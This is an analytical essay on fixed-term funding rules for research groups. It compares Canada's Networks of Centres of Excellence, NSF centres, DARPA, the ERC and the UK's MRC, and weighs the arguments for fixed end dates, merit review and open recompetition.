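# Sunset Clauses and Institutional Continuity in Long-Term Research Programs

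## What fixed-term funding rules are, and how four funders use them

In research funding, a sunset clause is a rule that ends a funder's support for a group on a set date, whatever the group's performance. Funders adopt such rules to push groups toward other sources of money and to make room for new groups. Funded researchers tend to object that the rule breaks up something that took years to build. Four large public funders set time limits, though not all on the same thing: Canada's Networks of Centres of Excellence (NCE), a program that from 1989 paid for research networks spread over many universities; the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for university research centers; the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which runs high-risk research programs for the US military; and the European Research Council, the European Union's funder of individual scientists.

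In October 1997 the Canadian Genetic Diseases Network, an NCE network based at the University of British Columbia, won an award of C$18 million on the recommendation of an international review panel. According to UBC Reports' *Genetic Centre of Excellence gets federal funding guaranteed to 2005* (1997), the money covered four years, and the government committed to three more. These would be its last years of NCE funding, because the rules limited a network to two seven-year terms. By 2004 the network had received C$62 million, and its chief executive, Ron Woznow, credited it with spin-off companies that had raised C$300 million in risk capital. The cut-off date remained 1 April 2005. In Research Money's *Resentment resurfaces over NCE program's 14-year funding limit*, Woznow said he "never thought they would keep the 14-year rule."

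Four other founding networks, in protein engineering, bacterial diseases, robotics and microelectronics, faced the same date. The rule was supposed to encourage networks to become self-sufficient, able to survive on other money once the founding funder leaves, and to make room for new ones. Supporters of the networks had already lobbied the government to drop it, and failed. The consultant Dennis Rank, who evaluated the whole program for its managers, thought the "14-Year Sunset Rule" was probably its most contentious regulation (*Evaluation of the Networks of Centres of Excellence*, 2002). His respondents held strong opinions for and against the rule, and he did not think the evidence was good enough to side with either.

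The word "sunset" comes from US state politics. Colorado passed the first sunset law in April 1976, and a Denver lawyer, Craig Barnes, coined the term: "It's like the end of the day for these agencies," Barnes explained to Licata, in *Sunset laws*. By 1982, according to McMurtry (2002), in *Federal Sunset Proposals*, 36 states had some version. (The political scientist Theodore Lowi, in the Ripon Society's *Lowi's Intent and the Origin of Sunset*, complained amiably that the campaign group Common Cause had stolen the idea from him and given it a catchier name.)

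Colorado's version was less strict than Canada's. It covered 39 boards that licensed or regulated occupations from barbers to hearing aid dealers, and it abolished each board unless the legislature voted to keep it for another six years. The legislature could renew a board any number of times. The NCE rule also ended networks automatically but had no such vote, so officials set a network's last day before it began work.

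### Four clocks

The genetics network reached two time limits at once, which makes them easy to confuse. Award length is how long one grant runs before a new funding decision is needed. The cap on total support is how long a group may receive support from the same funder across all its grants. The network's last award, which ran seven years, and its fourteen-year cap ended on the same day. That day, four younger NCE networks began second awards, also seven years long, with a further review due in the fourth year, as Research Money's *Four NCEs approved for seven more years* reported. These networks still had half their cap left.

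The third period is project length, the time that one piece of research should take. A center usually runs many projects within one award, but a funder can also organize everything around projects and support no lasting groups. The fourth is the maximum time the funder's own staff may stay in their jobs.

A complaint about "short-term funding" can refer to any of these, and the remedies differ. Longer awards don't help a network that has reached its cap, and if the cap is lifted, a group must still reapply every five years for the funding it needs to survive.

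Laboratory heads worry from month to month about their runway, the time for which their group's funding is guaranteed. Award design can protect it even under a hard cap. NSF's Science and Technology Centers, a program of large university centers dating from 1987, were originally limited to 11 years each. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of the National Science Foundation's Science and Technology Centers Program* (1996), each award ran for five years, but the renewal proposal was due in July of the third. If it succeeded, a new five-year award began the next February and covered years 4 to 8. A second renewal, in year 6, led in the same way to an award for years 7 to 11. Because the awards overlapped, a center that failed either review still had two years of funding in which to wind down. If the awards had run back to back, with a decision at the end of each, the runway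 would have fallen almost to zero every five years.

The table lists the time limits for five programs run by the four funders. A dash means the program's rules set no such limit.

| Program | One award | Cap on total support | One project | Funder's own staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCE networks | Seven years, later five | 14 years, later 15 | The network chooses, within its grant | – |
| NSF Engineering Research Centers | Five-year agreements, with renewal reviews in years 3 and 6 | 11 years; 10 from the class of 1998 | The center chooses, under a strategic plan | – |
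| NSF Science and Technology Centers | Five years | 11 years at first; now five plus five | The center chooses | – |
| DARPA | Within the life of a program | None on a laboratory | The agency chooses; programs average three to five years | Two-year appointments, extendable to four |
| European Research Council | Up to five years for most grants | None overall; some grants only once in a career | The researcher proposes; same length as the award | – |

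### How hard each limit is

The Canadian cap looks like the firmest in the table, but it changed repeatedly. The program had a two-term limit from the outset, according to *Walking into the sunset*, the Networks of Centres of Excellence's farewell to the first networks. Under the program's *Letter of Intent Guide* for the 2005 competition, a network that had used both terms could get nothing further except a small research management grant of up to C$500,000 over two years. In December 2008 the program agreed to go down to two five-year terms except in "special circumstances", as Research Money's *NCE program agrees to sweeping changes in response to international review* (2008) reported. Networks later worked under a more generous limit of three five-year terms.

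Then in 2017 the program let networks that had exhausted their 15 years compete for five more. It expected at least 40 percent of the money to go to new networks, but it reserved no share for new or existing ones. A spokeswoman for one of the granting councils said in University Affairs' *Research networks facing funding cut-off get thrown a lifeline* that researchers had often asked for an end to the limit, and that nobody could predict the rules of later competitions. No later competitions took place, and in December 2018 the government began moving the money to a broader fund, while the Networks of Centres of Excellence offered existing networks due for renewal a final three-year grant. A network planning its last decade around the cap would have had to change its expected end date more than once.

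Canada and NSF also have different requirements for groups whose funding is ending. The Networks of Centres of Excellence's *Program Guide* (2018) barred a network from making new commitments past its final fiscal year but let it request one extra year to finish. The network had to plan a "legacy" but did not have to show that it would survive. Rank found that many networks believed they did have to show this, and spent considerable effort on plans for self-sufficiency that the program's managers said they had never required.

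NSF has funded Engineering Research Centers, which join university engineers with industrial partners, since 1985, and it calls the end of a center's funding graduation. It set an 11-year limit on that funding in 1986 at the request of the White House budget office, according to the Engineering Research Center Association's *NSF Program Management*. NSF's governing board later limited all center awards to 10 years, beginning for these centers with the class of 1998. Support rises from about $2.5 million a year to $4.2 million over the first eight years, then falls over the last two. A center seeking its sixth-year renewal has to submit a business plan for operating without NSF funding. After graduating, it may apply for a new award, but only with a substantially different vision, according to *Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers* (Williams and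 Lewis, 2010). The Science and Technology Centers now follow a similar pattern. The three that NSF launched in 2026 get about $6 million a year each for five years and may then compete for up to five more.

DARPA has no sunset clause for groups because it does not aim to maintain groups. It employs about 100 program managers, who run some 250 programs. When a program ends, the agency moves the money to other priorities, and even a successful university laboratory has to find a place in another program. DARPA also limits its managers' terms, offering recruits two years that may be extended to four (*What is a Program Manager?*). Managers usually stay less than five years (*Program Managers*). The agency regards these deadlines as the source of its urgency.

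The European Research Council applies its limits to individual researchers. Its Starting, Consolidator and Advanced Grants, for scientists at successive career stages, run for up to five years and carry basic maximums of €1.5 million, €2 million and €2.5 million. Two rarer kinds can last longer: Synergy Grants, for teams of two to four lead researchers, run for up to six years, and the new Plus Grants run for four to seven. The council's *ERC Work Programme 2027* (2026) allows a researcher to hold a Starting Grant and a Consolidator Grant only once each in a career, but sets no such limit on Advanced Grants. A researcher may lead only one main grant at a time, but can apply for the next when the current one has less than two years to run after the call's deadline, so someone who keeps winning can be funded without a break. This comes close to recompetition, in which an existing group applies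 again, against newcomers, with no limit on how often it may win.

### What a group builds up, and what can move

Each of these limits affects a group's accumulated capacity, which is what it has built up besides its published results. This capacity has five parts: people and their unwritten know-how, working relationships, equipment and data, routines, and reputation. Some of these are easier to transfer than others when a group closes.

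People are the easiest part of a program to move, because scientists who change jobs take their know-how with them. But networks often pay only part of a person's salary. ArcticNet, an NCE network for research in the Canadian Arctic, covered part of the salary of a technician who supported all the work in Melissa Lafrenière's laboratory at Queen's University, as Lafrenière told University Affairs' *Arctic research at a "crossroads" as network funding winds down*. If nobody else covers that part, the know-how still moves with the person, but perhaps out of research altogether. People who have moved may also be hard to find. DARPA warns users of its archive of finished programs that the managers and support teams may no longer be available to answer questions.

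Equipment and data can move if somebody will take them. The European Research Council lets scientists who change institutions ask to transfer their grants, and the terms can include equipment that the project bought and used exclusively. Under the Networks of Centres of Excellence's *Competition FAQ*, the university or other body that housed a network's administrative office kept the files after closure. ArcticNet also maintained the Polar Data Catalogue, a collection of very different Arctic datasets. A catalogue is harder to preserve than files because it gradually becomes less useful without maintenance.

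The research icebreaker *Amundsen* had separate funding and could sail without ArcticNet. ArcticNet coordinated scientists' time on board. That coordination is a routine, as are the ways a group shares out scarce equipment, picks projects and gets field data into a common format. A successor can copy the written procedures, but its members have to learn to work by them, so routines barely transfer unless most of the group moves together.

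Relationships fall in between. Two scientists who trust each other can keep collaborating from anywhere. A network like ArcticNet, which had roughly a thousand people at 34 universities, needs meetings, a central office and time to form. Donald Woods, once scientific director of the bacterial diseases network, remembered its members as fierce competitors for grants, jobs and students, and thought their attitude had taken some years to change. Peter Frise, whose automotive network AUTO21 closed in 2015, could have applied to restart it under the 2017 rules but declined, citing the huge effort of building all the connections. Woods and Frise both led networks and had reason to value them highly, though Frise was passing up possible funding.

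When a center closes, its scientists keep their own reputations, but the center's reputation is lost. Part of the center's reputation came from its funder. Directors of Engineering Research Centers told Williams and Lewis that NSF status had helped attract industrial sponsors and state governments. That status ends with the award, even if the center continues with the same staff in the same building. The salvage share is the fraction of a closed group's capacity that stays productive elsewhere, and much of the dispute over sunset clauses is about how large it is.

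Fixed terms matter most for long-horizon research, meaning work that should produce its results only after one award has ended. What counts as long-horizon depends on the funder: a six-year problem does at DARPA, but would have fitted inside one of the old NCE terms. In 1977, Licata anticipated the same difficulty with Colorado-style laws, because an agency reviewed every five years may be working on something that will take decades and may have little to show at its review. The NCE program told applicants that they should show impacts within each five-year cycle, which it described in its FAQ as "such a short timeframe". An eight-year project can survive that requirement with one successful renewal. Lafrenière's sampling of snow, soil and groundwater from Arctic watersheds is a harder case, because a record of a changing climate becomes more valuable with every added year and has no natural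 end.

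## The case for a fixed end date

People who defend fixed end dates usually start from the budget. By March 2001, the NCE program's 22 networks took up its whole budget of C$77.4 million a year, according to Research Money's *Networks of Centres of Excellence program looking ahead* (2001). The government had raised that budget by C$30 million only two years earlier. Unless the government raised it again, a new network could start only when an old one stopped.

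Rank asked members of the program's expert panels and selection committee about the 14-year rule. Their opinions were split, but they favored forced sunsets more than the networks' own officials did. They argued that the money could support new ideas and new networks, and noted that most similar programs abroad also had such rules, often with shorter limits. Rank chose panel members partly because they did not benefit directly from the program, which makes their view worth more than a network director's. Many researchers and industrial partners also found 14 years appropriate, though only 12 percent of the researchers and 10 percent of the partners he surveyed replied.

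Jean Saint-Vil, who was running the program's secretariat in 2016, told Henderson that "people with new ideas need space" and that only a time limit could create it (*NCE sunset clause questioned by successful networks as funding expires*, Henderson, 2016). Saint-Vil added that the best researchers in a closing network could form a new one and apply again.

The UK's Medical Research Council recently acted on similar reasoning when it decided to replace its units with time-limited centers. It was then spending about 40 percent of its £548 million annual budget on long-term institutes, centers and units, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientists fear funding threat to 'stellar' MRC research units*. UKRI, the council's parent body, gives one justification in *MRC institutes, units and centres*, which is that the need for a unit changes over time, and good progress may lead universities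 to absorb its approach into their ordinary research.

Ending old programs frees money for new ones, but funders still need good proposals to spend it on. In 2000, NSF had set aside money from graduating Engineering Research Centers to start six or seven new ones. According to the Engineering Research Center Association, reviewers judged most of the proposals incremental and recommended only two. NSF spent the rest on seven small groups working on computer simulation at the nanometer scale, which nobody had planned. One of them, at Purdue University, built nanoHUB, a website where other researchers could run simulations.

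The budget argument shows only that some groups have to stop. A funder could review every group and stop funding the weakest, however long they have been running. Defenders of a fixed end date doubt that funders would do this.

### Why a date, when funders could judge

The American limit dates to 1987, when President Reagan used his State of the Union address to call on federal agencies to set up science and technology centers. NSF asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and a panel of 11 chaired by Stanford chemist Richard Zare finished its work in three months, according to Mervis's *Panel Refines NSF Centers*. The panel wanted each center to have "a finite life", with stable funding for at most nine years and a visit from outside reviewers every three. It warned that centers may in time resist new ideas and new members. The panel added in the National Academies' *Some Cautionary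 Observations* that a center's size and administration could also obstruct innovation.

Zare's panel put less weight on a fixed end date than later defenders of the idea have. It named the review procedure as the safeguard against ossified centers, with university administrators also keeping watch. NSF adopted both the reviews and the nine-year limit, adding two years for winding down, for a total of eleven.

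Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) give a more precise account of why reviews may fail in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, using a model of a lender and an applicant. Every project costs one unit of money per period. A good project finishes in one period and repays more than it cost. A poor project takes two periods and then returns an expected amount $P$, net of what the lender spends on monitoring it. The applicant knows from the start which kind of project it is, but the lender finds out only after spending the first unit.

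If the project turns out to be poor, a lender who stops has lost 1, while a lender who pays for the second period ends up with $P - 2$. Paying is better whenever $P$ is greater than 1, even though the project as a whole loses the lender money unless $P$ is at least 2. If $P$ is 1.4, for example, the lender loses 1 by stopping and only 0.6 by continuing. Continuing is the better choice by that point, so the lender continues, however firmly it promised to stop.

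A lender that cannot commit to stopping poor projects encourages people to apply with them. In Dewatripont and Maskin's main case, applicants with poor projects gain something private, such as reputation, if the project is completed, but end up worse off if the lender stops it halfway. They apply because they expect the lender to keep funding them. If the lender could bind itself in advance to stop, they would not apply, and it would lose nothing on them. The economist János Kornai had named the general condition the soft budget constraint, after seeing socialist firms run up losses knowing the state would cover them. Dewatripont and Maskin argue that this happened because the state could not credibly promise to stop.

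Their remedy is to divide the money among lenders. If the first lender has only one unit, it must persuade a second lender to finance the second period in return for a share of the proceeds. The second lender cannot see how carefully the first has monitored the project, and the first monitors less because it now owns only part of the result, so the poor project becomes worth less. If $P$ falls below 1, nobody will refinance it, and applicants with poor projects know this before they apply.

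A sunset clause gives a research funder a cruder commitment of the same kind, because an official facing a 14-year-old network with a half-finished program does not get to compare 0.6 with 1. Dewatripont and Maskin were writing about banks and planned economies, so applying their model here is an analogy, and it fits the end of a network's life better than the beginning. In their model, the threat works only because a weak applicant who is stopped ends up worse off than one who never applied. Hardly anyone is worse off for having had 14 years of funding. A cap that late will not keep weak groups from applying, so early reviews have to deal with them.

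NSF designed the third-year review of its Engineering Research Centers to remove weak centers quickly and make way for stronger teams. Between 1987 and 2014, three of the 21 first-generation centers failed this review, as did two of the 29 in the second generation and none in the third. No center ever failed the sixth-year review, although NSF made several repeat it. The Engineering Research Center Association attributes the decline in third-year failures to clearer criteria and better guidance for new centers. That may well be right, but reviewers could also have become more reluctant to close centers.

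Canada's Networks of Centres of Excellence (NCE) program is evidence that a funder can end support without relying on a fixed end date. By the end of 2001, eight NCE networks had lost their program funding, years before any network reached the 14-year cap. One of them, the Canadian Aging Research Network, had chosen not to reapply, partly because of the administrative load, but the program evidently stopped funding the other seven.

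Lobbying is another reason to prefer a fixed end date. By 2002 most NCE networks and their board chairs were pressing the program to drop its 14-year cap. In a letter dated 19 March, the chairs asked that any network that successfully completed 14 years be allowed to apply for seven more. Without a cap, each network would argue for its own extension to officials who had worked with it for over a decade.

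### Deadlines, risk and planning

DARPA's office directors make a different argument, based on how a deadline affects the people working under it. DARPA prints managers' leaving dates on their ID badges. Justin Sanchez, who headed the biological technologies office when DARPA (2016) collected its staff's views on innovation, thought that people who can be fired only for making a mistake do "just enough not to mess up". Stefanie Tompkins of the defense sciences office thought that people become warier of risk the longer they stay, and refine their work when they should start afresh. A new manager also has no loyalty to a predecessor's programs and can cut them.

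DARPA gives examples of both habits. Its hypersonic glider failed about nine minutes into each of two test flights, and the agency named the glider's manager, Chris Schulz, program manager of the year. In 2015 it stopped developing a vehicle for launching small satellites from an aircraft, after tests showed that the fuel was dangerously volatile.

People who had chosen to work at the agency told these stories about it, and the deadline in them applies to the funder's staff. A center director whose whole team will lose its funding might well become more cautious. The 1996 National Academies review of NSF's Science and Technology Centers started from the opposite assumption to these stories, that long and stable funding should encourage risk-taking. One researcher told Rank that even a major review at three years discouraged people from taking on more students and postdocs.

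The planning argument has firmer support. Most of the eight Canadian networks that lost their funding early had not expected it and had no transition plan. A network with a known end date can at least prepare. NSF makes preparation part of its reviews. It delayed one Engineering Research Center's sixth-year renewal because the visiting team thought the center's plan for self-sufficiency would leave only a collection of separate researchers. The center passed after its director rewrote the plan. NSF also tapers funding over the last years, by about 20 percent a year in years 10 and 11 for the first Science and Technology Centers.

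Planning can also waste effort. The NCE networks made needless plans for self-sufficiency, which virtually nobody Rank consulted thought a network could achieve.

The case for a fixed end date leaves open how long the term should be. The 1996 panel looked at 25 Science and Technology Centers and found that some had met their goals before their 11 years were up, so it suggested that a shorter award "might be appropriate". But it recommended cutting the award by one year, from 11 to 10, and keeping the two-year wind-down. It thought the existing arrangement was working well, and that centers take a long time to build and need a long-term commitment. The panel also did not want a hard cap. It rejected the view that existing centers had had their chance and should not compete again, though it did not want them to become permanent either.

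### The best groups end too

Peter Frise, whose AUTO21 network received C$81.3 million over 15 years, wrote that the sunset clause "makes no sense, adds no value, is illogical". The clause closes a network that is doing excellent work at the same point as one that has run out of ideas. Research Money's *Editorial* (2016) accepted the reasons for the clause, given limited money, but called it a serious impediment when governments wanted to scale up whatever worked. It proposed a larger budget, or criteria for extending successful networks.

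A larger budget only postpones the problem, since the NCE program had used up its 1999 increase within two years. Extensions for successful networks are harder to refuse. Drawing on the commitment argument, defenders of a fixed end date reply that a general exception for success brings back the judgment that the rule was meant to remove. Nearly every network can point to successes after 14 years, and officials would again be weighing money already spent. Some of Rank's respondents suggested allowing perhaps two exceptional networks to continue. That would preserve part of the commitment, because networks would have to compete for a fixed number of places.

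The old units of Britain's Medical Research Council could receive up to £10 million a year but faced a decision every five years. Its new centers can have up to 14 years, at no more than £3 million a year, according to Times Higher Education's *MRC unit closures a 'disaster' for curiosity-led research*. In that article, the Nobel laureate John Walker said he was extremely concerned by the loss of the units. In *Letter from Lord Vallance to Lord Winston*, the science minister, Patrick Vallance, argued that seven-year cycles and a lighter review would leave scientists more time for research, and pointed out that existing units could apply. Because the council cut the maximum budget at the same time, the scientists' anger is poor evidence about end dates alone.

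Canada's cap weakened in roughly the way its defenders would predict. Henderson (2017), in *Editorial*, noted that the Stem Cell Network won two more years of money in the 2016 federal budget by going straight to the government and bypassing the program's competition and peer review. ArcticNet's executive director, Leah Braithwaite, soon said that her network would welcome similar treatment. The following year the program let every expired network compete again. The NCE program had committed itself to the cap, but the government above it had not and was willing to act as a second funder.

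Dewatripont and Maskin also provide the best theoretical support for objections to a fixed end date. When they add good projects that are slow but very profitable to their model, a lender who can credibly refuse to refinance loses those too, because capable applicants choose quick, modest projects instead. In this extended model, lenders can end up either refusing to refinance or being patient, and everyone is better off when they are patient, even after the losses on poor projects. Committing to an end date is worthwhile only where few of the best projects need longer than the term allows.

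## The case against cutting off working institutions

Most of the people who ran Canada's networks objected to the 14-year rule because they thought the program should judge networks by their results rather than their age. In the letter that Rank quoted, the board chairs wanted successful networks to "retain their identities, their infrastructures and their missions intact". Saint-Vil's later advice, that the best researchers in a closing network should form a new one, would not have met that wish, and it had already proved hard to follow. Research Money reported that the protein engineering and bacterial diseases networks both approached the program with modified plans before their funding ended, and that the program turned both down.

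Ron Woznow of the genetics network wanted merit to decide whether a network kept its funding. Rick Schwartzburg, who managed the robotics network, had worked in the NCE program when it introduced the sunset rule and understood the politics behind it. He came to think the rule was self-defeating because it withdrew public money after that money had taught companies and students to work together: "We're creating activity and you want to end it?" Peter Frise made a similar complaint in a 2016 paper on the legacy of AUTO21. He called the rule "a loss to the country and its economy that is inexplicable" (Silva, 2017, *Sunsetting and former NCEs thrown potential new lifeline in latest competition*).

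If funding is to depend on merit, reviewers must be willing to close a group that no longer deserves its money. Britain offers some evidence that they can be. Until recently the Medical Research Council (MRC) evaluated each of its units every five years, in an 18-month process that included peer review and a site visit. W. J. Astle, a statistician in one of the units and an officer of the Cambridge branch of the university union, said in a June 2024 university debate, printed in the Cambridge University Reporter, that these evaluations sometimes led to the closure of a research group and occasionally of a whole unit. He said the closures of the previous decade implied that a unit lasted about 30 years on average. Vallance, the science minister, told the House of Lords that roughly one unit had closed and another had opened each year (Hansard 2024). With 20 units, that would put the average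 nearer 20 years. Some units may have closed for reasons other than a bad review, such as a director's retirement, but the MRC did end units without giving them a fixed end date.

### Work that outlasts the term

Louis Fortier, ArcticNet's scientific director, had a more specific objection about long climate records like Lafrenière's. He told Silva that if the measurements stopped, "the value of what has been done in the past drops immensely", whereas each added year made the whole series much more valuable.

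Simple statistics bear out the second half of this. Suppose a team takes one reading a year, and each reading is a steady trend plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. After $n$ years, the standard error of the estimated yearly trend is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}}$$

That comes to about $0.060\sigma$ after 15 years and $0.021\sigma$ after 30, so doubling the length of the record makes the estimate nearly three times as precise. In an ordinary experiment, doubling the number of readings improves precision by only about 40 percent. If the funding stops after 15 years and a successor starts again with instruments that nobody can calibrate against the old ones, the two teams together still take 30 years of readings, but the error is about $0.042\sigma$, twice the error from one unbroken record. Real climate readings are correlated from one year to the next, which usually makes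 the gains smaller.

The formula gives less support to Fortier's claim about the past. Ending the funding leaves the first 15 years of readings as informative as before, but it removes the chance to add the next 15, which would have been worth far more.

Fortier's argument is also a stronger case for continuing the measurements than for keeping the group that takes them. The MRC told applicants for its time-limited centers that they could not use the money to set up or maintain cohorts, which are groups of people whose health researchers follow for years. The MRC (2022) funds cohorts through separate routes, with their own specialist assessment, so a center can close while its cohort continues. A funder that supported Arctic sampling separately in this way would still need someone to allocate time on the ship.

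Other work takes a long time to produce results. Rank heard that the cap was unfair to networks in medicine, where products take years to reach the market, and in agriculture and forestry, which need the same research infrastructure for decades. Many of his respondents thought this was a good argument, but they also wanted any extension to depend on how well each network had done, whatever its field. Those two views are hard to combine, since a network in a slow field may have little success to show when it applies.

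The favorite British example is the MRC's Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, where scientists worked out how to sequence DNA and make monoclonal antibodies. Its scientists have won 12 Nobel Prizes, and it has earned the MRC more in commercial income than it received in 60 years of funding, according to the UK government's *Independent Review of the UK’s Research, Development and Innovation Organisational Landscape* (2023). The laboratory shows what long-term funding can do at its best, but it is poor evidence of what an average institute would do with 60 years of funding, because it is used as an example for its unusual success.

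Fixed terms change which problems people propose. The MRC requires that the main objectives of its new centers be achievable within 14 years, so a team with a 25-year problem has to narrow it or seek funding elsewhere. Dewatripont and Maskin's extended model predicts this loss of slow but valuable projects.

### Who pays next

Defenders of the cap expected good networks to find other money. André Salama, who led the microelectronics network, had strong industrial backers and still concluded that "we can't expect industry to pay 100%". A company that pays for basic research cannot keep the results from its rivals, and it has little reason to maintain equipment that they share. In 2000–01 the networks' outside partners, which included hospitals and government agencies as well as companies, contributed C$38 million in cash. That was about half of what the program spent, and it supplemented public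 money that others had already committed.

Some of Rank's respondents calculated that, to support itself, a network would have to build up at least C$25 million to C$30 million from its inventions and use the interest to supplement industry funding. They considered this unrealistic even for the most successful networks.

The bacterial diseases network is a partial exception. Its board decided to wind it down in part because new money for bacterial research had appeared elsewhere, though other funders were not willing to pay for the network itself. Its chief executive, Ying Gravel, had "no regrets" but was sure that things would be lost.

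Searching for money also takes up the time of the people who run a group. As its last year approached, the genetics network asked Senator Jack Austin to help find new public funding, explored continuing jointly with the protein engineering network, and applied for the program's small transition grant. Steve Withers, who led the protein engineering network, said that its members had not given up but that "the system is rigged against us". Nobody measured how much research these efforts displaced.

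### Britain's institutes and units

Paul Nurse, a Nobel-winning geneticist and the director of the Francis Crick Institute in London, turned these complaints into a general position when he led the British government's 2023 review. His main concern was cost. Research needs money for the project, administration, technical facilities and the laboratory building, and British funders tended to cover the first while leaving much of the rest to the host. He asked for long-term core funding that met the full cost, including money for an institute's leaders to spend as they judged best. He had heard that some recently founded institutes were in trouble because their funders had thought about the building but not enough about how to keep it running.

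Nurse wanted every institute to have an agreed mechanism for closure, and he favored defined time limits for units, the smaller groups of up to one or two hundred researchers. He thought institutes could be hard to close once their mission was out of date, and reported hearing that people saw some of the large old ones as "too big to fail". He also thought they could promote too many people from within. His case is therefore against abrupt endings and underfunding more than against sunset clauses as such. Public institutes are still asking for money. *NRO to UKRI* (2026), published in March by the NRO Group, an association of about 40 of them, called for sustainable funding of national research capabilities.

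The MRC had by then taken the opposite approach. In July 2022 it announced new centers for work with the potential to succeed within 10 to 15 years, and said it was making "no judgement" on the importance of any field. Each of its 20 existing units, spread across eight universities, could apply to become a center once its last five-year award ran out, on equal terms with newcomers. The MRC planned to make at most two awards a year, so even if existing units had won every one, funding all 20 would have taken ten years, and their last awards end well before that.

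The MRC also pays for less at the new centers. It covers 80 percent of a center's full cost and, after a transition period, no more than 30 percent of a lead researcher's time. It pays for support staff only if they directly serve the center's research. John Walker, who ran the MRC's Mitochondrial Biology Unit, told Times Higher Education that some people had stayed with him for 20 or 30 years after their doctorates. He thought the new system had no place for these gifted experimenters, who were not suited to leading a group.

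All three units that had applied had failed by January 2025, according to *Over 600 signatories, including two Nobel prize winners & Astronomer Royal* (2025), a statement from the university union UCU. The Glasgow unit was due to close that year, with 80 staff at risk of redundancy. However, a later winner took over curiosity-driven work from an existing unit, the Brain Network Dynamics Unit.

Cambridge had six units with more than 550 staff. The university learned of the plan in late 2021, but the board it set up to handle the change first met in November 2023. Seven months later, unit staff said at a university debate that they still did not know whether they would have jobs. Michael Anderson, who had given up a chair in Oregon to study memory at the Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, said that "ambitious plans for the future gave way to fear and uncertainty". Astle pointed out that senior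 scientists had little incentive to stay and help write an application when they might be made redundant if it failed. According to the student newspaper Varsity, the University Council said it "is not possible" for Cambridge to absorb the units' costs.

The Epidemiology Unit, whose application had failed, became part of a university institute in April 2026. Cambridge's Board of Scrutiny, an internal watchdog, counted 29 redundancies in addition to other departures, in a passage reprinted in 21 Group's *Cambridge University and the MRC Units* (2026). According to Times Higher Education's *Cambridge ‘mishandling’ job losses after MRC funding changes* (2026), the leaders of three neuroscience programs were leaving Cambridge in December 2026, and scientists losing their jobs accused the university of mishandling the process.

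These events weaken the argument that a fixed end date helps staff plan. Cambridge had years of notice, but its staff still could not plan because they did not know what the university would do when MRC funding ended. The events are weaker evidence against time limits in general, because the units had hired people on the understanding that good work would keep the units open, and the MRC later changed those terms. A center that opens with a 14-year life can recruit accordingly. The MRC argues that its new centers offer staff more security, since universities will employ them on ordinary open-ended contracts.

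Nobody yet knows whether the new model produces better science. In December 2025 the MRC's governing council asked for evidence that the model was working, and accepted that a full answer might not be available until the centers had run for two or three years (Bryan and Vellender, 2026, *Minutes of the MRC Council Business Meeting*).

### The centers nobody founded

Almost everyone quoted so far against cutting off a working group led or worked in one. Any incumbent can make the same case, and many mediocre ones would do so sincerely. The people who would have run the next center don't know who they are, so they don't sign open letters or meet ministers. Vallance argued their side to the Lords, saying that funders must close some things and open others, "otherwise things become ossified".

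Incumbents' views differed. Some of the network officials Rank consulted thought that networks could finish what they had set out to do within 14 years. Some people outside the networks also supported lifting the cap. In 2017 the advisory panel that reviewed Canada's support for fundamental science recommended letting networks with a basic research mission compete for funding beyond the program's limits, and Saint-Vil cited this recommendation as one reason for opening that year's competition to them.

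Starting a new center also takes time. Rank found that leaders spent most of a year applying for a new network, usually with a poor chance of success, and that winners needed another one or two years to get running, up to a seventh of a 14-year term. A funder loses this startup time whenever it replaces a working network with a new one, though a network that had run out of ideas could easily waste more.

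The best reply to the objection is that the board chairs were asking only for a chance to apply again, with no guarantee of success. Whether this answers the objection depends on whom they would have had to compete against, which the passage Rank quoted does not specify. The existing networks were already using the program's whole budget, so if each had only to convince reviewers that it was still good, every renewal would have kept out a new network whose proposal the reviewers never saw.

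## The case for renewal by open competition, and where the three views part

Open recompetition deals with this problem by making reviewers read newcomers' proposals too. An existing group keeps its funding only if reviewers prefer its plan to the others. Supporters want no cap and no presumption of renewal. The system also needs long notice and a taper, because otherwise one bad review in any round could close a group.

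The 1996 National Academies panel made this case for the Science and Technology Centers. It thought some of the old centers' subjects were still important. It also noted that those centers had experience running a center, equipment in place, collaborators who already worked well together, and trained managers and advisers, all of which new applicants lacked. Yet it wanted existing centers to have "neither advantages nor penalties" in the competition. That is hard to arrange. If a practiced team gets more done, reviewers who ignore its experience are penalizing it. But incumbents also know how the funder thinks and what its reviewers like to read, which has little to do with research, and nobody has found a way to credit the experience without also rewarding that knowledge.

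### The Materials centers

NSF has run a program like this since 1994. Its Materials Research Science and Engineering Centers are university groups that study substances from polymers to superconductors. Each has two or three teams, typically of 6 to 12 professors, and instruments that the whole campus can use. An award lasts up to six years and pays about $3 million to $4.5 million a year. Under NSF's call for proposals, *Materials Research Science and Engineering Centers (MRSEC)*, existing centers compete openly with new applicants. Their past results are "an important consideration", but so is their willingness to take up "substantially new research topics".

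Columbia University shows how a center can last under those rules. In August 2026 it won its third award in a row since 2014 and announced that the center would shift its focus to electronic materials for semiconductors and quantum devices, according to the university's *Columbia Wins National Science Foundation Materials Research Science and Engineering Center* (2026). This partly answers the worry that old centers ossify, since the subject changes while the institution stays. Such a shift would suit Lafrenière's Arctic sampling badly, because a long record is valuable only if the sampling stays the same.

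The program grew out of university laboratories for materials research that DARPA, then called ARPA, began founding in 1960. NSF took them over in 1972. According to the National Research Council's *The National Science Foundation's Materials Research Science and Engineering Centers Program* (2007), eight of the ten laboratories that NSF was supporting in 1993 had Materials centers in 2006, and seven of those eight dated from the DARPA years. Several groups that DARPA started therefore lasted more than 40 years, although DARPA does not aim to maintain groups.

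Centers do lose, however. NSF had 24 Materials centers in 1996, and over the next ten years it ended ten and started 13, so a little under a quarter of the centers closed in each six-year term. *The NSF MRSEC program* (2025), a post on a blog about nanoscale physics, gives a similar figure, putting the usual success rate for centers up for renewal at around 80 percent. At that rate, about half the centers would survive three renewals and the average center would last 30 years, which is also the figure Astle gave for the old MRC units in Britain. Both systems let reviewers close groups, and the typical group still lasted at least twice as long as the Canadian or American caps would have allowed.

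The turnover is good evidence that reviewers will close an existing center when they have a better proposal, but it does little to show that they close the right ones. The National Research Council's committee visited more than a dozen campuses and tried several ways of measuring what the centers had achieved. It could not separate the research the centers had made possible from research that would have happened anyway, because every scientist involved also had other grants.

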